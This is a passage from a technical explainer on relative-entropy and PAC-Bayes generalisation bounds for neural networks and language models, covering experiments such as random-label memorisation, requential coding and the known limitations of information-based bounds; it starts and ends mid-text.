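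$$\mathrm{KL}(g_b\,\Vert\,q)=-b\,\langle U\rangle_b-\log Z(b).$$

In its derivative, the two terms with ⟨U⟩_b cancel and only b Var_b(U) remains. The relative entropy is zero at b = 0, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_\beta\,\Vert\,q)=\int_0^\beta b\,\mathrm{Var}_b(U)\,db.$$

Integration by parts turns this integral into the area under the training-loss curve from the section on theorems. In physics, b²Var_b(U) is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm a body by one degree. Physicists find entropy differences by measuring the heat capacity at many temperatures, dividing by temperature and integrating over temperature. Plummer likewise interprets fluctuations of the log-likelihood as a specific heat.

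In the lamp example, the variance of the number of wrong entries is 2.50 at b = 0, 2.35 at b = 0.5 and 1.97 at b = 1. If we multiply each variance by b and join the resulting points with straight lines, the area under the lines is 1.08 nats, compared with the exact relative entropy of 1.11 nats.

For a model too large to solve on paper, the procedure is:

1. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures from 0 to β.
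2. At each rung, run a random process such as Langevin dynamics whose stationary distribution is g_b, and wait until it settles.
3. For many draws, calculate the loss on the whole training set, and record its average and variance.
4. Add up the contributions of the rungs.

It matters where the rungs are placed. The table shows where the relative entropy comes from when a learner estimates a mean from 100 observations that average zero.

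| Range of b | Contribution with prior variance 1 (nats) | Contribution with prior variance 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.41 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Total | 1.81 | 8.71 |

With the vague prior, 87% of the total comes from b below 0.1, so ten evenly spaced rungs would miss most of it. In *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012) describe a common remedy, which places rung i of K at (i/K)⁵ to crowd the rungs near zero. They tested it on regressions with three parameters and 42 specimens of pine, using 10,000 sampling steps at each rung. The estimate of the log evidence was off by an average of 0.66 nats with ten rungs and 0.006 with 100. Using the variances as slopes to correct for the curve between rungs cut the ten-rung error to 0.10 with almost no extra computation.

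Neural networks are much harder to sample. In *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil ran a form of Langevin dynamics that uses small batches of examples. With 8,000 examples, they used nine inverse temperatures between 0 and 64,000 on the average loss, the coldest equivalent to b = 8 on the total loss. They knew of no adequate test of whether a run had settled, so they stopped it when a slow running average of the loss no longer fell. By their calculation, even telling β from 2β reliably would require impractically small step sizes, about 10⁻⁷ in their smallest network.

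Some of the resulting errors are harmless because they only raise the estimated relative entropy. Taking the loss at the warmer end of each interval makes the area under the curve too large, and so does stopping runs early at the intermediate rungs. An error in the final loss is more serious because the formula multiplies it by β. At β = 64,000, a final loss that is 0.01 too high lowers the estimate by 640 nats. The variance formula gives too small an estimate when the sampling process is trapped in one region of weights, because the loss then fluctuates too little. This makes the guarantee look better than it is.

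Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrated their estimates. They trained the same network on the same inputs with random labels from two classes, for which the true error is ½. They found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the estimated relative entropy and still get a bound of at least ½. This factor was 0.77 for handwritten digits and 0.89 for photographs. They applied the same factor to the network trained on real labels, assuming that sampling errors distort both estimates in the same proportion. The calibrated bounds stayed above the test error in every case they tried. They can justify the assumption only for a simplified linear model at very low temperature, so the calibrated bound is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks.

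## Does relative entropy track overfitting in real networks?

A network that has memorised random labels has far more relative entropy than the same network trained on real labels. Researchers have also used relative entropy to prove guarantees about overfitting for networks with millions or billions of weights. The evidence is weaker for finer comparisons, because networks that all learn real labels can differ a good deal in relative entropy yet overfit by nearly the same amount.

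### Memorising random labels

Achille and Soatto replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so that a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. They trained a small version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on this data with their penalty of β times the relative entropy to a fixed prior.

The theory predicts the same switch at β = 1 as in the lamp example, for any training set size or network design. With ten classes, each random label contains log 10, or 2.30, nats of information.

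The network did switch abruptly from fitting the random labels to ignoring them near β = 1, for several training set sizes. Achille and Soatto then trained three networks on 10,000 randomly labelled photographs, with values of β from 0.01 to 100. The networks were the small AlexNet, an all-convolutional network, and a ResNet, in which signals can skip layers. All three switched at similar values somewhat below 1, with the ResNet closest to 1.

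They also measured how much information memorising takes. They fixed β at 0.1 and trained the network to convergence on 30,000 photographs, randomising a larger share of the labels each time. The information in the weights rose with the share of random labels, by about 3 nats per photograph when all the labels were random. The arbitrary constant in their measure is the same for every network of one design, so it cancels out of this comparison.

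Three nats is more than the 2.30 nats in a label, as expected, because relative entropy to a fixed prior can only overstate the mutual information. The excess may explain why the switch came early. If storing a label adds 3 nats of relative entropy and reduces the training loss by 2.30 nats, it lowers the objective only when β is below 2.30/3, or 0.77.

With real labels, the network still learned without much memorising over a wide range of β above 1, and its accuracy on new photographs was highest near β = 1. The information it needed levelled off as the training set grew, whereas the information needed for random labels grew in proportion to the number of photographs.

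In a last experiment on real labels, Achille and Soatto compared two ways of making a network more complex. When they added weights, the error on new photographs fell and then levelled off. When they varied β instead, the error followed a U-shaped curve. It was high when β was large and the network stored too little, and when β was small and the network stored too much.

So a penalty on relative entropy controls overfitting in a way that the number of weights does not. But Achille and Soatto produced the U-shaped curve by varying one setting for a single network design and dataset. The curve doesn't show that, of two networks trained in the ordinary way, the one with more relative entropy overfits more. Alemi and Fischer's toy experiment didn't settle this question either.

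### The first useful bounds

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed the first informative guarantees for trained networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained the networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, so random guessing is wrong half the time.

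They obtained each bound in four steps:

1. Draw random starting weights and train the network with stochastic gradient descent until it fits the training images almost perfectly.
2. Take as the prior a Gaussian centred on the starting weights, with the same variance for every weight.
3. Take as the posterior a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
4. Adjust the posterior's centre and variances, and the prior's variance, by gradient descent to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible.

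The prior can be centred on the starting weights because they were drawn at random before the data were used. Its variance depends on the data, so Dziugaite and Roy chose it from a list fixed in advance and added a small term to the bound to account for the choice, much as one does when choosing a temperature. The noisy networks misclassified nearly 3% of the training images, compared with at most 0.2% for the original networks.

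| Hidden layers | Weights | Relative entropy (nats) | Bound on the noisy network's error | Noisy network's error on new images | Original network's error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 1 layer of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 2 layers of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 2 layers of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
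| 2 layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 3 layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 1 layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 (no information) | 0.503 | 0.508 |

With real labels, the upper bounds on error range from 16% to 22% and hold with a probability of 96.5%. They apply to the noisy networks, not the original ones. The bounds are loose, since the noisy networks' measured error was about 3%, but earlier bounds for networks of this size had given no information.

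The last row is the clearest evidence that relative entropy detects overfitting. For the network with one layer of 600 units, relative entropy was 39 times as high after fitting random labels as after fitting real ones, and the bound for random labels does not exclude any error rate.

Even so, the relative entropy for random labels is much higher than the information needed to fit them. The 55,000 binary labels contain only 38,100 nats. The noisy network got 11% of them wrong, and that accuracy requires storing only about 18,800 nats, less than a tenth of the measured figure. Dziugaite and Roy point to two sources of excess: the independent noise in each weight, and the many equivalent settings of the weights, which a single Gaussian does not account for.

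Relative entropy does not track overfitting among the six networks with real labels. The network with three layers had the lowest error on new images, 1.3%, but the second-highest relative entropy. The network with the lowest relative entropy tied for the highest error, 1.8%. All six fitted the training images almost perfectly, so these errors are nearly the same as their generalisation gaps. The differences are small for a test on 10,000 images, so the table is weak evidence that overfitting falls as relative entropy rises, but it does not support the expected increase.

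In these experiments, relative entropy partly reflects network size. Widening each of the two layers from 300 to 1,200 units multiplied the number of weights by seven and the relative entropy by 1.5, but did not change the error on new images.

### Language models with a fixed amount of data per weight

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood in nats per token. The simplest theorems don't apply because this loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on one another.

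Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, handled the unlimited loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, so that no token has a probability close to zero. To handle the dependence, they kept the context of each training token fixed and bounded how much worse the model would do, on average, if the source drew that one token again. This token-wise bound doesn't directly apply to new documents. A bound for whole documents is much harder to obtain because there are far fewer documents than weights. Finzi and colleagues report that it requires compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

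Their bound on this gap depends on C, the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With V possible tokens, its main terms are

$$C\log V+\sqrt{2C}.$$

Smaller terms account for the variability of the loss and the harm from rounding the weights. The leading term of an earlier bound on the same gap grew with the square root of C. For C = 0.14 and a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, that term was 2.85 nats, while the new bound's leading term, C log V, is 1.50 nats.

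Finzi and colleagues studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. If each weight takes b bits, C is b log 2/20, or 0.14 nats per token at 4 bits. In their example, which uses 3 bits per weight, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, and random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives 11. The bound is therefore informative, but the gap it allows is almost as large as the training loss.

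They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of language models from 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they picked the version trained on closest to 20 tokens per weight and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it. The bound improved as the models grew, and so did the training loss.

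Relative entropy can't explain that improvement, because with 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is the same for every model. The bound fell because the training loss fell, and because larger models had a less variable loss and rounding degraded them less.

Finzi and colleagues tested whether larger models store less information per weight by estimating the information in each model from its training history. They plotted training loss against the number of tokens seen and took the area between the curve and its final level. The relative entropy of a Gibbs posterior is a similar area, with inverse temperature in place of tokens. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token should shrink as models grow. But no actual code has this length, so the estimate cannot be used to prove anything about the gap. For the Pythia models,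 the estimate was also larger than the 4-bit count, and Finzi and colleagues expected it to be smaller than that count only for models with 20 to 30 billion weights.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a real code that captures how little a model stores. It builds on prequential coding, which sends the training data in batches, instead of the weights, so that the receiver can train an identical model. The weakness of prequential coding is that it has to reproduce the exact training text, so every batch needs extra bits for the randomness in word choice that even a perfect model can't predict.

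The receiver doesn't need that exact text to end up with a good model, because any text of the same kind would do. Requential coding uses two models. The student is the model that the sender wants to transmit, and the teacher, which only the sender has, trains on real data. Both sides agree in advance on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and the seed of a random number generator. They then repeat these steps:

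1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. The receiver has the same student and the same seed, so the receiver can generate the same list.
2. The sender uses the teacher to accept one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

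The number in the third step takes about as many bits as the relative entropy of the teacher to the student. If this relative entropy is K bits for a batch, the number takes at most K + 2 log₂(1 + K) + 5.21 bits on average. The extra terms are negligible for the batches of half a million tokens that Qiu and colleagues used. The code for the finished student is therefore about as long as the sum of these relative entropies over all training steps.

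Suppose the data are colours, the teacher predicts red with probability 0.9, and the student still gives each of the two colours probability ½. Requential coding takes 0.368 nats per colour, or about 368 nats for a batch of 1,000, whereas prequential coding takes 693 nats to send 1,000 particular colours. Once the student has also learned to predict red 90% of the time, the requential code length for a batch falls almost to zero, but the prequential code length falls only to 325 nats because the colours are still random.

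This relative entropy compares two distributions over text, but the theorems need a relative entropy between distributions over weights. As for any coded model, a code of L bits for the student bounds the relative entropy over weights to the prior by L log 2 nats. The prior is valid because neither the code nor the student's starting weights depend on the training data.

Nobody sends models this way, because the sender would have to search through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the relative entropy, about 10¹⁶⁰ for the 368-nat batch of colours. Qiu and colleagues skip the search, draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the relative entropies, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They can do this because a bound only requires that the code exists. They also proved that the length of the real code would stay close to this sum,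 and estimated the difference at under 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

The teacher has to stay close to the student, because every nat of difference between them lengthens the code, but it also has to be far enough ahead for the student to learn from it. Averaging the teacher's recent weights shortens the code, as does occasionally resetting the teacher to a copy of the student and training it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The student pauses during this recovery, so this step adds nothing to the code.

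#### What the code lengths show

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on two billion tokens of text or of image pixels. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. For language models with 20 tokens per weight, the requential code was about 1 bit per weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reducing the code length from 4 bits to 1 bit per weight lowers the sum of the two main terms in the bound of Finzi and colleagues from 2.03 to 0.64 nats per token.

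The code also became shorter per weight as the models grew, which tightened the bounds. With two billion characters of web text for every model, and each character a separate token, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 nats per character at 1.7 million weights to 1.38 at 247 million. Random guessing among the 96 characters gives 4.56 nats. With 20 characters per weight instead, the bound limited the largest model's gap to 0.26 nats.

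These results support relative entropy as a measure of overfitting risk more strongly than those for the digit classifiers. Larger models reached any given loss with a shorter code, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold, so code length no longer rises with model size. The bound also followed the loss on new data as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues point out that larger models use more computation to produce their codes, which may account for part of their advantage.

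They then trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling with each epoch, or pass through the data, but the code length rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one epoch. A measure of overfitting should behave this way, because further passes give a model more chance to memorise. However, the loss on new data may not be lowest at the same point. The code can also only grow, so it still includes anything the model learned early on and later forgot.

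A large relative entropy need not mean overfitting. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained models for one epoch on five billion tokens from several sources and compared the code lengths. Random strings and endlessly repeating strings gave short codes, images gave longer ones and text gave the longest. The model trained on text stored the most because text contains the most structure that a model can learn. Differences in relative entropy between datasets therefore reflect the data more than they reflect memorising.

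The guarantee covers the student, which learned only from text that the teacher accepted. A model trained in the ordinary way has no such code, and distilling it into a student (training the student on its outputs) gives a guarantee for a somewhat different model. The bound is also still token-wise. The prediction that the gap would vanish for very large models is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the five largest models on each dataset.

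### Bounds for fine-tuned and quantised models

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, the base model, so the prior can be centred on it. The relative entropy then measures only what fine-tuning changes, and the billions of original weights add nothing to it. This applies Alemi and Fischer's suggestion that fine-tuning works because it starts from a good prior.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a method that trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The training sets ranged from about 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks.

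A language model samples its answers at random, so an answer to the same question may earn a reward on one attempt and not on the next. Zhu and colleagues rewrote each answer as a fixed function of the question, the weights and a separately drawn list of random numbers, so the random numbers can be treated as part of the data. With 64 answers per question, the uncertainty from sampling became negligible.

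The update also had to be very small. They first trained a teacher with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by changing only a few numbers, which scale fixed random changes to the weights, and rounded each number to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

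The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the student's. On three of the four kinds of task, the code-length penalty was 7% to 8%, or roughly 5,000 nats. When the researchers trained the small update directly with rewards, without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. With ordinary LoRA on the same model, the code was so long that the bounds gave no information.

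Different weights can also produce the same behaviour, and a code that names particular weights is then longer than necessary. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) count versions of a model as one if they have the same loss on every input. Their models are quantised, meaning the weights and intermediate results take only a few possible values. In a tiny example with nine binary weights and two levels of precision, three of the 1,024 versions give the same answers on all 125 inputs. Naming one version takes 10 bits, but naming their shared behaviour takes only log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits.

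For six small four-layer language models, this lowered the bound on the loss by 2% to 5%. The bounds ranged from 0.599 to 0.657 bits per prediction, compared with 0.629 to 0.672 for an ordinary compressed code. The gain is modest, but it confirms Dziugaite and Roy's suspicion that part of the usual count is redundancy. On larger models, with 1.7 and 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian mostly measured how many weights in the output layer can change without altering the predictions. In the larger model, 27,550 weights could flip their signs in any combination, with at most a 0.26% chance that any of these combinations would alter the predictions for a new piece of text. These results don't measure the generalisation gap.

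The smallest counts come from language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five such judges on four benchmarks. In one judge with eight billion weights and 32 layers, they trained a single number per layer and rounded it to 2 bits, which takes 64 bits. Each layer also had its own 16-bit scale for turning the rounded value back into a weight, which added 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers cut the total from 576 to 80 bits.

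This matters when there are few labelled examples. If a judge errs on 10% of 10,000 training examples, the formula that Lamb and colleagues use guarantees an error on new examples of at most 21% for the 576-bit update and 14% for the 80-bit update. In all 40 of their comparisons, the update with the shared scale had the tightest guarantee, with little loss of accuracy.

Lamb and colleagues also found that the tightness of the bound depends more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the base model. This is expected from the theorem, because the base model is part of the prior and only the update has a code length. The result confirms that a judge can still learn something useful from a very small update, but it is not independent evidence that relative entropy predicts overfitting.

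The rule that a prior must not depend on the training data applies to the base model too. The general-knowledge tasks of Zhu and colleagues include MMLU, a test that was public for years before Qwen3.5 was. If a base model's developers trained it on some of the same tasks, the guarantee no longer strictly holds. It also doesn't hold if the tasks in use differ from those in training.

### Compared with a held-out test

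Engineers can usually learn more about a model's error by testing it on held-out data. For the digit classifiers, a guarantee from held-out images put the error at about 3%, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound only put it below 16% to 22%. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) finds that, for neural networks in general, the best bounds remain significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. A bound does let engineers train on every labelled example, which is why Lamb and colleagues use one for judges with little safety data.

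Relative entropy may help explain why a model generalises, which a held-out test can't do. Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds good weights only where a large region of nearly equally good weights surrounds them. Their results fit this hypothesis. With real labels, the original trained weights stayed well inside the region that the noisy network covered, but with random labels, the weights had to move considerably before the bound stopped improving.

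But the explanation is incomplete, because the bounds allow far more overfitting than occurs. The noisy digit classifiers had gaps between 0.005 and 0.008, and their bounds allowed gaps 19 to 35 times as large. Relative entropy rules out that these networks merely memorised their training images, but it leaves most of the difference between memorisation and their actual performance unexplained. The experiments also don't show why training reaches such regions. Finzi and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the course of a language model's training loss indicates that the model has stored little, but doesn't explain why the loss takes that course.

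## When does relative entropy give the wrong signal?

A small relative entropy guarantees a small generalisation gap, but a large relative entropy can have causes other than overfitting. The prior may be wide or badly placed, or networks with different weights may behave identically. In some learning problems, an accurate model must contain a lot of information about its training data, even though it hardly overfits.

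### Different weights, same behaviour

A hidden unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

$$1\cdot\max(0,\,2x)+3\cdot\max(0,\,-x).$$

The first unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has −1 and 3. Swapping the units only changes the order of the two terms, so the output stays the same for every x. But the list of weights changes from (2, 1, −1, 3) to (−1, 3, 2, 1), which is a different point in the space of weights.

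Suppose the prior gives both points the same density, as a Gaussian centred on zero does, and the posterior is a narrow bump around one of them. Replacing this posterior with an equal mixture of two such bumps, one around each point, lowers the relative entropy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, because each bump has half the original density. The predictions, the training loss and the generalisation gap stay the same.

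A layer with h units has h! equivalent orderings, so a posterior that picks one can have up to log(h!) nats of unnecessary relative entropy. This is 15 nats for 10 units, 364 for 100 and 3,242 for 600. Networks with ReLU units also have continuous families of equivalent settings, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Along such a family, the excess grows without limit as the posterior narrows.

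Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separate this excess from the rest. Let k be the behaviour of a network, meaning its predictions for every input. Choosing weights amounts to choosing a behaviour and then one of the settings that produce it, so p(w) = p(k)·p(w|k), and the same holds for the prior. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms, and averaging them under the posterior gives

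$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(k)\,\Vert\,q(k)\bigr)+\Bigl\langle\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(w\mid k)\,\Vert\,q(w\mid k)\bigr)\Bigr\rangle.$$

The first term on the right measures the choice of behaviour, and the second measures the choice among equivalent weights. In their example, four settings produce two behaviours, A and B.

| Setting | Behaviour | Prior | Posterior | Evened-out posterior |
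|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Relative entropy (nats) | | | 0.713 | 0.020 |

Both posteriors choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so they make the same predictions. Of the 0.713 nats, only 0.020 come from the choice of behaviour. The other 0.693 (log 2) come from always picking the same one of two equivalent settings.

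The loss depends only on behaviour, so the PAC-Bayes theorem also holds for distributions over behaviours. A bound can therefore use only the first term, the relative entropy between those distributions. For example, if 3,242 of a network's 5,000 nats come from a layer of 600 units, leaving out those nats lowers the square-root bound for 60,000 examples from 0.20 to 0.12. Honavar and colleagues point out that this is the old inequality applied to behaviours. The first term is also the smallest relative entropy that any posterior with the same mix of behaviours can have, so evening out the posterior without changing that mix would give the same bound.

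The order of the units matters less in large networks. A layer with 4,096 units and 4,096 inputs has 16.8 million incoming weights, which take 46.5 million nats to store at 4 bits each. The order of the units accounts for about 30,000 of those nats. This excess appears when a single peak around one trained network is used to describe the posterior. An exact Bayesian posterior has no such excess if the prior is symmetric under reordering of the units, because the posterior then has the same symmetry.

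No one can yet compute the behaviour term for a large network. Honavar and colleagues leave that to future work, along with networks whose predictions are nearly but not exactly equal. Their result doesn't show that networks with many equivalent settings generalise better.

### An attempt to avoid counting weights

In October 2026 Sumit Vashishtha tried to remove the number of weights from the bound in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*. His prior is a distribution over possible sources of data, based on the equivalent of 10 imaginary images spread evenly over the space of possible images. Updating it on the 60,000 real training images gives a posterior over sources. Training acts as a fixed function from sources to weights, so each distribution over sources produces a distribution over weights.

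Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the relative entropy between them. The relative entropy over weights is therefore at most the relative entropy over sources, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. To calculate it, Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the probabilities of the cells. For six handwritten-digit classifiers with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights, the bounds on the error ranged from 16.1% down to 8.8%. A simple Gaussian bound on the same networks rose from 45% to 947%.

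However, the proof has a gap. Dividing the images into cells also applies a function to both distributions, so it too can lower the relative entropy but never raise it. The theorem needs the full relative entropy, which is infinite for this prior because a source drawn from the posterior gives some probability to the exact training images, while a source drawn from the prior has no chance of doing so. If a single cell contained every image, the formula would give zero, and the bound would rule out substantial overfitting by any learner on a large dataset.

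In Vashishtha's results, the bound for all six networks is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points. The cells don't depend on the labels, so a network that memorised random labels would get the same 8.7 points and a bound of about 9%, even though it would be wrong on 90% of new images.

### Accurate learning can require a lot of information

Relative entropy can be large even without redundant weights, because in some problems the predictions themselves must contain a great deal of information about the data. The clearest examples come from stochastic convex optimisation, in which a learner picks a point w in a ball to minimise the average of many bowl-shaped losses, one per example. If the losses have bounded slope, stochastic gradient descent needs about 1/ε² examples to come within ε of the best possible loss, however many dimensions w has.

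Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that the mutual information between data and weights must nevertheless grow with the number of dimensions d. The proof uses d coins, each with an unknown bias. One training example consists of one toss of every coin, with heads written as +1/√d and tails as −1/√d. The learner outputs d numbers w, and its loss on an example z is the sum of the squared differences between w and z. The argument runs as follows:

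1. The best w is the true average of the examples. The learner's excess loss is the squared error in its estimate of a coin's bias, averaged over the coins. A small excess loss therefore requires good estimates for most coins.
2. An estimate that is better than a fixed guess must depend on how the coin landed. The fingerprinting lemma, a tool from research on data privacy, gives a minimum for the correlation between the estimate and the tosses.
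3. Livni proves that two correlated quantities must share a minimum amount of mutual information, so each well-estimated coin adds at least that much.
4. The coins are independent, so these amounts add up, and the total grows in proportion to d.

The number of examples doesn't have to grow, because every example contains a toss of every coin.

Suppose the learner averages 100 examples of fair coin tosses. The average contains 3.03 nats of information about the tosses of each coin, or about 30,300 nats for 10,000 coins. The gap is 0.02 for any number of coins. Because the loss lies between 0 and 4, σ = 2 and the Xu–Raginsky bound for 10,000 coins is 49, far above any possible gap. Overfitting is hardly possible in this problem. Livni notes that a standard argument limits the gap for every choice of w, and with 100 examples this limit is 0.2 on average, even for a learner that tries to memorise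 the tosses.

Livni's theorem shows that the minimum grows with d, but its constants are tiny. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 0.01, the proven minimum stays below one nat until d exceeds about 10³⁰. The bound of 49 uses only the range of the loss. For independent coins, the theorem behind that bound also holds with σ = 2/√d, which cancels the growth with d, but using this σ requires knowing more about the source.

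### Gradient descent on a shop's sales

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) describes problems in which the generalization gap of gradient descent shrinks like 1/√n while several information-based bounds stay constant.

One of their constructions is like a shop with 2n² products, where each of n customers buys one at random. The model gives every product a score, with the squares of the scores adding up to at most 1, and its loss on a customer is minus the score of the product bought. With n = 100, there are 20,000 products. Gradient descent starts with all scores at zero and takes 10,000 steps of size 0.001, which raises the score of each product bought once to 0.1. The scores of products nobody bought stay at zero.

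The average loss is −0.1 on past customers and −0.0005 on new ones, so the gap is about 0.1. With 10,000 customers and 200 million products, the gap would be about 0.01.

The scores reveal who was in the training set. Each customer is paired with another who could have taken their place. If one product in the pair scores 0.1 and the other scores zero, the customer who bought the first product was in the training set. This test fails only if the other customer bought a product that is also in the training set, which has about a 0.5% chance. The proof uses the calculation behind the birthday paradox. With 200 purchases from 20,000 products, the chance that all the purchased products differ is 37%, and it stays close to that for larger n. The scores therefore reveal nearly the maximum of log 2 nats of information about each pair, for any n. The corresponding bound on the gap is about 2.4, but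 no gap in this problem can exceed 2.

Adding noise doesn't always help. Haghifam and colleagues give another construction, in which the number of weights grows exponentially with n. They add equal Gaussian noise to every trained weight, a common way to obtain bounds for neural networks. If the noise is weak, the information still grows at least in proportion to n. If it is strong enough to hide the data, it changes the loss by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. No noise level avoids both problems, even one chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem with a probability that doesn't shrink with n, at least when the prior is the average posterior. Haghifam and colleagues left open whether they also fail with other priors.

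These worst-case results show that such bounds cannot explain why gradient descent works on some convex problems, but not that the bounds fail for a particular neural network and dataset.

### Measuring information about single examples

Measuring the information about each example separately, as Bu and colleagues do, makes the value for a noise-free sample mean finite instead of infinite. It doesn't solve Livni's problem, because Livni's lower bound also applies to the sum of these per-example amounts. If each of 100 examples records one flip of each of 10,000 fair coins, their average contains about 50 nats about each example.

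Livni and Shay Moran showed that any learner that can find the cut-off between two classes of numbers must reveal an unlimited amount of information about its data. The bounds that pair each example with a possible replacement resolve this counterexample, because they count at most log 2 nats per example. They also give the best possible rates for such tasks.

This repair fails for the shop, because nearly every pair reveals the full log 2 nats. It also fails for the coins if there are many more coins than examples. Livni observes that a learner can always get a bound that doesn't depend on d by using only about √n of its n examples, but this bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), which is slower than the n^(−1/2) that the problem allows. Livni leaves open whether a learner can reach the best rate while keeping the paired information well below √n.

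### Measuring information in predictions

Bounds can also measure what a network's predictions or losses, rather than its weights, reveal about the training data. The order of the hidden units then no longer counts, because it doesn't affect predictions. A copy of the training set hidden in the last digits of the weights no longer matters either, because it has almost no effect on predictions. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues derived a prediction-based bound that researchers can compute for trained networks and gives useful values.

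In the shop, however, anyone who sees both losses can tell which customer was in the training set, just as they could from the scores, because the loss is −0.1 on that customer and almost always zero on the replacement. The same happens with the coins when there are many more coins than examples, because the loss is noticeably lower on examples that contributed to the average.

### Adding stability

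A learner is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its loss on any example. If β is the largest possible change, the expected gap can't exceed β, because it is the average difference between the loss on an example when it is in the training set and the loss on the same example when another has replaced it.

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, combined this idea with information. They traced the failures of the earlier bounds to a constant factor, the range of the loss, which stays the same however many examples there are. Their proof compares the losses of two models whose training sets differ in one example, so the factor becomes β. If the learner is stable, the bound is at most

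$$\sqrt{2}\,\beta\,\sqrt{I_1},$$

where I₁ is a paired measure of information about one example. It never exceeds log 2, or the mutual information between the weights and that example.

In the shop with 100 customers, replacing one customer moves the list of scores by a distance of at most 0.14, so β is at most 0.14 and the bound is 0.17. As n grows, β shrinks like 1/√n and so does the bound. According to Wang and Mao, the same reasoning fixes the bound for the construction with exponentially many weights. It also works for a learner that averages Livni's coins.

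Stability can also give the wrong signal. Suppose each example is a single toss of a fair coin, written +1 or −1. The learner chooses whichever value was more common, and its loss is minus the product of its choice and the toss. One toss can reverse the majority, so β is 2, the whole range of the loss. But the choice gives at most log 2 nats, or one bit, of information about all the tosses together. Haghifam and colleagues used this problem to show that the information bound is sometimes close to the true gap.

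The table gives the gap and the bounds for each problem with 100 examples. The column for information alone uses the Xu–Raginsky bound.

| Problem | Actual gap | Bound from information alone | Bound from stability alone | Bound of Wang and Mao | Range of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
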